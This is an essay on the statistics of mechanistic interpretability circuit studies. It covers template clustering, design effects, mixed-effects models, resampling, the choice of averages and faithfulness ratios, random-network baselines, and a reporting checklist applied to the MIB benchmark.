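Every filter narrows the population, often by more than its description suggests. Gemma-2 2B, for example, answers 65% of *MIB*'s addition prompts correctly. If its errors on a prompt and on that prompt's counterfactual were independent, only 42% of pairs would pass a filter that requires both answers to be correct.

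Filters can also unbalance a balanced design. If one template keeps 450 of its 500 prompts and another keeps 100 of 500, the first makes up 82% of the final set. Researchers should report the number of prompts before and after each filter, separately for each relation and template. In studies of recall, those counts should cover any screening for shortcuts, such as PrISM's.

### The fixed-effect fallacy

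In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark described a common mistake in language research, which he called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Researchers tested people on a short list of words and generalized to the whole language, using statistics that allowed for differences between people but not between words.

*Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) explains the fallacy with a thought experiment from Coleman (1964). Suppose people are equally good at some task with nouns and with verbs. One experimenter picks a few of each, and the nouns happen to be slightly easier. With enough participants, the difference becomes statistically significant. Another experimenter picks different words and gets a significant result in the opposite direction. Each result is true of the words its experimenter picked, but neither supports a claim about nouns and verbs in general.

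The experimenters should have treated the choice of words as a random effect, which varies from one list to the next, but they treated it as a fixed effect, which would be the same for any other list.

Adding participants makes the problem worse. Frossard and Renaud (2020), in *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli*, imagine many laboratories timing how quickly people recognize pictures of landscapes. Each laboratory compares pictures whose file size is an odd number of bytes with pictures whose file size is even. File size has no effect on recognition, but in any set of pictures one group will be slightly easier by chance. With enough participants, almost every laboratory will find a significant effect, half in each direction.

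In a mechanistic study, the templates correspond to the pictures, and the names that fill them correspond to the participants. Adding 10,000 more names to the same 15 templates is the same mistake as recruiting more people to look at the same pictures.

Ball and colleagues showed how large the effect can be in a language model. They asked GPT-4 to count how often one word appears in a list built from two words, using 500 random lists for each condition. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

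| Length of list | Question first | List first, then question | Question first, with "airedale" and "aspidistra" instead of "mango" and "peach" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 89.0 | 96.6 | 91.2 |
| 20 | 48.2 | 76.2 | 29.6 |
| 30 | 12.4 | 43.6 | 7.4 |

For lists of 20, the usual margin of error on the first figure is about 4 percentage points. Moving the question to the end shifted accuracy by 28 points, and changing the words shifted it by 19. Ball and colleagues describe the usual margin as a lower bound on the real uncertainty because it accounts only for the random draw of lists. The statistical argument doesn't depend on how well a model counts, so it also applies to current models, which are far more capable than GPT-4, which dates from 2023.

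### What 1,000 prompts are worth

Prompts from the same template tend to get similar scores, so each extra one adds less information than a prompt from a new template would. The intraclass correlation, *ρ*, measures this similarity as the share of the variance in scores that lies between templates. With *m* prompts per template, the cost of clustering is

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*.

The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect. If a study has 1,000 prompts, 100 from each of 10 templates, and *ρ* is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7, so the effective sample size is about 33 independent prompts. The table compares other designs with the same *ρ*.

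| Templates | Prompts per template | Total prompts | Design effect | Effective sample size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 30.7 | 33 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 300.7 | 33 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 15.7 | 64 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.7 | 270 |

Using ten times as many prompts from the same templates barely increases the effective sample size, while spreading the original 1,000 prompts over 100 templates makes it about eight times as large.

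Ignoring the clustering also produces false discoveries. Suppose a researcher compares two kinds of prompt that don't really differ, using separate templates for each kind. A standard test should give a significant difference 5% of the time. With *ρ* at 0.3 and normally distributed scores, a test that ignores templates gives one about 31% of the time with 10 prompts per template, 72% with 100 and 91% with 1,000.

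The value of *ρ* depends on the measurement, so a researcher can't reuse one from another study. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with 10 versions of the prompt and 100 responses to each. The prompt explained 36% of the variance in how original the ideas were but only 4% of the variance in how many ideas the models gave.

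Those shares include the differences between models, which don't arise in a study of a single model. Excluding those differences, and counting variation in how well each prompt suits each model as part of the prompt's share, raises that share to 82% for originality and 31% for the number of ideas. Most circuit studies report on one model at a time, so the higher shares are more relevant to them.

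### Relations, templates and entities

Prompts about facts are clustered in several ways at once, since each has a relation, a template and an entity, such as the country whose capital it asks for. A linear mixed-effects model can separate these sources of variation:

*y*ᵣₜₑ = *μ* + *a*ᵣ + *b*ᵣₜ + *c*ᵣₑ + *ε*ᵣₜₑ

Here *y* is the score on one prompt and *μ* is the mean over the target population. The next three terms are the deviations due to the relation, the template within that relation, and the entity within that relation. The last term, *ε*, is the residual. The model treats each deviation as a random draw and estimates its variance.

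If a study has *R* relations, each with *T* templates and *E* entities, and puts every entity into every template, the variance of its overall mean is

*σ*²(relation)/*R* + *σ*²(template)/*RT* + *σ*²(entity)/*RE* + *σ*²(rest)/*RTE*.

Only the number of relations reduces the first term. Take a variance of 0.02 for relations and 0.01 for each of the others. Two designs with 1,000 prompts then give very different results:

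| Relations | Templates per relation | Entities per relation | Standard error of the mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 5 | 100 | 0.105 |
| 20 | 5 | 10 | 0.034 |

A researcher who treated the prompts as independent would report a standard error of 0.007 in both cases.

To compare two circuits on the same prompts, the researcher adds a fixed effect for the circuit. If one circuit's advantage may vary from template to template, the model needs another random term. Leaving such terms out can invalidate a result. Frossard and Renaud describe a 2015 study of make-up preferences and hormone levels whose authors retracted it solely because their model allowed only for differences in average level. But overly complex models were also unreliable in Frossard and Renaud's simulations, so adding every possible term isn't a safe default.

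*Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* (Hagmann, Meier and Riezler, 2023) uses mixed-effects models to compare machine learning systems. It also shows how to include properties of the text, such as word rarity, in these models to test whether one system's advantage depends on them. A study of factual recall could likewise include the popularity of each prompt's subject to test whether a circuit works less well for obscure people.

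### Resampling whole templates

The bootstrap needs to follow the same structure. The researcher draws templates with replacement, then draws prompts within each chosen template, and repeats the circuit search on the resampled prompts. Redrawing only the prompts keeps every template in every resample, so the interval leaves out variation between templates, which is the largest source of uncertainty. This is true even if the circuits meet the 0.8 guideline for the Jaccard index.

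Haase and colleagues give a 95% interval of 35.8% to 37.1% for the share of variance in originality that prompts explain, but they calculated it by resampling responses to the same ten prompts. The interval is good for those prompts, but the uncertainty for prompts in general is much larger. If prompt effects are normally distributed, a 95% interval for the variance between prompts, estimated from ten prompts, runs from about half to 3.3 times the estimate.

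Even a correct procedure gives poor intervals when there are few templates. With three templates, there are only ten different resamples, and one draw in nine contains the same template three times. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) recommends a simpler method when the researcher wants to know about cluster averages, which is to reduce each template to its average score and analyse those averages. The multiplier for a 95% interval is then 2.26 for ten templates and 4.30 for three, compared with the usual 1.96.

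Suppose the scores in the example with 1,000 prompts from 10 templates have a standard deviation of 0.2. Treating the prompts as independent gives a margin of error of ±0.01, while analysing the ten template averages gives ±0.08.

When there are few clusters, Lin advises against the usual cluster-robust standard errors and suggests bias-corrected methods or sensitivity analyses. Researchers should also report the number of clusters and the intraclass correlation so readers can judge the effective sample size. None of these methods can correct for types of template missing from the sample.

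### Which average to report

If 900 prompts of one kind score 0.9 and 100 of another kind score 0.1, the pooled mean is 0.82. Weighting the two kinds equally gives 0.5.

The pooled mean is right if the prompt set contains the two kinds in the same proportions as the target population. For example, it suits a claim about how well a circuit explains the model's answers to typical users if the prompts are a fair sample of what users ask. The equal-weight mean is right when each kind counts as one case, as in a claim about relations in general. It is also safer when the number of prompts of each kind reflects only how easy they were to collect. If the researcher knows that the second kind makes up 30% of the population, the correct figure is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, which neither mean gives.

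The choice of weighting can change the average substantially. Hernandez and colleagues' linear map for capitals had an LRE faithfulness of 0.88 on 16 facts, while the one for landmarks' countries had 0.36 on 565 facts. The mean is 0.37 if the facts are pooled and 0.62 if the two relations are weighted equally.

Weights also affect which edges enter a circuit. Suppose an edge has an attribution score of 0.8 on the 100 prompts and 0 on the 900. Its pooled average is 0.08, which may fall below the cut-off, but its average is 0.4 if the two groups get equal weight. A plain average of scores also gives more weight to prompts with large effects. Under the conductance scores that Wu and colleagues use, the scores of any set of edges that together carry everything from input to output add up to the full model's effect on each prompt, so a prompt with an effect of 4 counts for as much as 40 prompts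 with an effect of 0.1.

Researchers can instead set the weights by choosing how many prompts of each kind to include. One *MIB* task tests whether a method can change what a model represents about a city's country without changing what it represents about the city's continent or language. Half of the prompts are about the country, and half are about another attribute. A method that replaces everything the model represents about the city succeeds on the first half but fails on the second.

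The separate scores of 0.9 and 0.1 belong in the paper whichever mean the researcher chooses, because neither 0.82 nor 0.5 describes any single prompt in the example. When the kinds of prompt aren't known in advance, clustering prompts by their attribution scores can suggest where to look.

### Ratios with small denominators

Circuit faithfulness is harder to average because it is a ratio. In this example, the full model has an effect of 4.0 on one prompt and 0.1 on another. The last column is the sum of the absolute gaps between circuit and model, divided by the sum of the model's effects.

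| | Effect on prompt 1 | Effect on prompt 2 | Mean of the ratios | Ratio of the means | Total gap / total effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full model | 4.0 | 0.1 | – | – | – |
| Circuit A | 3.6 | 0.4 | 2.45 | 0.98 | 0.17 |
| Circuit B | 3.0 | 1.1 | 5.88 | 1.00 | 0.49 |

Circuit A's ratios are 0.9 and 4.0, so their mean is 2.45, although the circuit is never more than 0.4 away from the model. The ratio of the means, 4.0 / 4.1, is much less sensitive to the second prompt because it equals a weighted average of the two ratios with 98% of the weight on the first prompt.

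The ratio of the means is also flawed, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Circuit B gets a perfect score despite being off by 1.0 on both prompts. The gap in the last column shows these errors.

Miller and colleagues argue, based on the IOI circuit's uneven scores on single prompts, that a good circuit should have low variance across prompts as well as a good average. Otherwise, very high and very low scores may balance out. They recommend reporting both the average and the worst case.

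Wu and colleagues defend the circuits with extreme scores, tracing those scores to near-zero effects in the full model. The plain difference between circuit and model showed the opposite trend and was usually larger where the full model's effect was larger. They conclude that the extreme scores mostly result from dividing by small effects, and that an overall measure should be more lenient towards prompts with such effects.

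Their explanation suggests the division isn't the only cause. On prompts with small effects, the attribution was spread over more edges, so a circuit of a given size captured a smaller share of it. The circuit really is a less complete account of those prompts, even if the shortfall is small in absolute terms.

The safest course is to report the ratio of the means, the total gap, the median per-prompt ratio and its interquartile range. Researchers who exclude prompts with small denominators should choose the cut-off before seeing the scores and report how many prompts it removes. For worst cases, a percentile is easier to compare across studies than a maximum, because the maximum tends to grow with the number of prompts.

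#### The prompts behind the patch

Faithfulness also depends on how the researcher patches the rest of the model. Miller and colleagues list six choices:

- the size of the units, such as heads or neurons
- whether to patch nodes, edges or whole paths
- the replacement value
- the token positions
- whether to remove information from a normal run or restore it to an altered one
- whether to patch the circuit or everything outside it

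No two of the seven published studies they reviewed made the same six choices. For the IOI circuit, patching edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially, while patching at every position lowered it. They advise testing a circuit in the form the claim describes, so a claim about edges should be tested by patching edges.

One of these choices involves a second sample of prompts, because mean ablation needs a reference set to average over. Wang and colleagues used about seven prompts per template. As Miller and colleagues enlarged that set, the circuit's score rose steadily. In a forum post about the work, they report that about four prompts were enough to reproduce the published 87%. They suspect that an average over so few prompts still contains traces of particular names and pushes the model towards specific wrong answers. A paper that uses mean ablation should therefore describe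 the reference set as carefully as the main set of prompts.

### Transfer matrices and noise floors

A transfer matrix shows how well each template's circuit works on every other template. The scores mean little without a noise floor, which should cover the choice of discovery prompts as well as test prompts. To include both, a researcher can repeat the search several times on each template and put the range of scores on the diagonal, as in this invented example:

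| Circuit found on | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Template A | 0.86–0.92 | 0.84 | 0.31 |
| Template B | 0.88 | 0.83–0.91 | 0.79 |
| Template C | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.85–0.90 |

Readers should compare the entries in each column with that column's diagonal entry. The circuits for A and B are interchangeable, since each scores within the other's range. A's circuit clearly fails on C, and C's clearly fails on A. B's circuit scores 0.79 on C, just below the range of 0.85 to 0.90, but the gap is too small to support a claim.

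Larger matrices need a stricter floor. Ten templates give 90 off-diagonal scores, so if each score has a 5% probability of crossing the floor by chance, there will be four or five false failures on average.

Averaging can also mislead when some scores are above 1. If a circuit scores 1.5 on one template and 0.5 on another, the average score is a perfect 1, but the average distance from 1 is 0.5. Researchers should calculate each template's distance from 1 before averaging.

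### Comparison with a random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. Because the analysis tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, it found regions that appeared to respond to the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has similar problems, since several of its methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

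Its remedy is to run the whole analysis on *B* altered networks that lack the mechanism in question, and then calculate

*p* = (1 + number of altered networks that score at least as well as the real one) / (*B* + 1).

With 20 altered networks, the smallest possible *p* is 1/21, or 0.048, so even a small number can give a significant result.

In one experiment, researchers trained linear probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using BERT's activations. Probes on every layer did far better than chance. But when the researchers repeated the analysis on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, probes on the trained model did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on the random copies. Much of the information a probe needs is already in the words of the review, and random layers preserve some of it. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, probes could partly locate places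 on a map from the input representations, before any layer had processed them. Probes on the trained model's final layers did only somewhat better than probes on random layers.

These experiments concern probes. Random weights are a less suitable comparison for circuits, because a random network has no consistent preference for the right answer. The denominator of the faithfulness formula would be close to zero, which makes the score meaningless. The right comparison depends on the claim:

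- For a claim that a circuit explains a behaviour, the minimum comparison is with random circuits of the same size. Mueller and colleagues use three sets of random edge scores. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the average distance from perfect faithfulness was 0.75 for random circuits and 0.03 for circuits found with EAP-IG.
- For a claim that a circuit is specific to one task, the comparison should be with circuits for other tasks. This is much harder to pass, as Li and Subramani's results show.
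- For a claim that two groups of templates use different circuits, the researcher can shuffle the group labels and repeat the comparison. The shuffle has to move whole templates, because moving single prompts would repeat the fixed-effect fallacy.

The last test can't give strong evidence with only a few templates. Four templates can be split into two pairs in only three ways, so *p* can't fall below 1/3. Ten templates can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so *p* can be as low as 0.008.

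*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) adds formal tests of whether a circuit performs as well as the full model, whether removing it eliminates the model's ability to do the task, and whether it contains redundant edges. The second test is a useful addition to faithfulness because a circuit can perform as well as the full model even when the model has a backup route that can still do the task after the circuit is removed.

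### Templates that nobody can list

One objection is that random effects assume a random sample, and researchers can't sample templates at random. Unlike countries, the ways to ask for a capital have no complete list to draw from, so researchers make up their own templates. A standard error for "templates in general" may therefore seem to have no clear meaning.

Frossard and Renaud answer the same objection for words and pictures used as stimuli. Treating stimuli as random effects means that the researcher could have chosen others and wants the conclusion to hold for those too. It doesn't require drawing the stimuli at random from a complete list. Psychologists also treat participants as random effects, although they rarely recruit them at random from all of humanity.

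This is a good reason to calculate the wider interval, but that interval doesn't make the templates representative. If one person writes ten templates in an afternoon, the interval describes the templates that person would tend to write, not the questions people type into a search box. Researchers can broaden the sample by asking several people to write templates independently or by taking sentences from existing text, and can then check whether the results differ by source.

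The alternative is to make a narrower claim, such as "On these 15 templates, with common English first names, this circuit reproduces 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference." This claim treats the templates as fixed, so the design effect for templates doesn't apply, and 1,000 prompts do give a small standard error. Such a claim is fine as long as the title and abstract are equally narrow. The fallacy is to present a result measured this way as a claim about templates in general.

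*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a similar view. It asks researchers to report which behaviour and type of explanation they chose, so that readers can treat the choice as an assumption. It doesn't prescribe a choice, and it accepts that some choices will favour the explanation the researchers prefer. It also exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses. A researcher looking for a first idea of how a model does something can reasonably start with ten prompts and no statistics.

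### A checklist, applied to *MIB*

The table lists what a study should report and how *MIB*, the most systematic benchmark for circuits, handles each point.

| What to report | What *MIB* does |
| --- | --- |
| Target population | Defines each task by its templates and word lists, or by an existing set of questions |
| Number of relations, templates and entities | Gives full counts for IOI; uses six templates for arithmetic |
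| Held-out templates | Keeps IOI templates, names, objects and places separate between the four sets |
| Effect of each filter | Gives accuracy by model and task; filters on correctness only in the part on single concepts |
| Counterfactuals and patching method | Fixes the counterfactual for every prompt and compares several replacement values |
| Weights | Averages addition and subtraction in the main results and gives both separately in an appendix; keeps easy and hard science questions apart |
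| Spread and intervals | Gives single scores for circuits in the main results |
| Results by template, and worst cases | Breaks the main circuit results down by model and task only |
| Transfer between templates | Tests circuits on new IOI templates, without a matrix |
| Null comparison | Includes random circuits, averaged over three seeds |

*MIB* samples prompts well but handles variance less well. Each IOI set has 10,000 prompts, but if the 43 templates are evenly divided among the sets, each set contains about 11 templates. With an intraclass correlation of 0.3, those 10,000 prompts would estimate a mean about as precisely as 37 independent ones.

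This matters less for comparing methods, the benchmark's main purpose. All methods run on the same prompts, so a template that is hard for every method lowers all their scores and has little effect on the ranking. It matters more for estimating how faithful the best IOI circuit would be on new sentences.

The results also suggest that the number of prompts can matter more than the precision of each measurement. Patching every edge directly gives exact effects, but on IOI in Qwen-2.5 the resulting circuits were on average 0.49 away from perfect faithfulness, compared with 0.15 for circuits found with EAP's approximate scores. Mueller and colleagues used fewer prompts for direct patching because it is slow, and they name the smaller sample as a possible cause. Scoring edges one at a time could also contribute, but EAP does that too.

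Methods that take variation between prompts into account have already done well on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* describes new methods that teams submitted to *MIB*, and reports that combining several methods and removing components with unstable effects were both particularly effective for finding circuits. Publishing the benchmark scores for each template could encourage more work of this kind and would require no new prompts.
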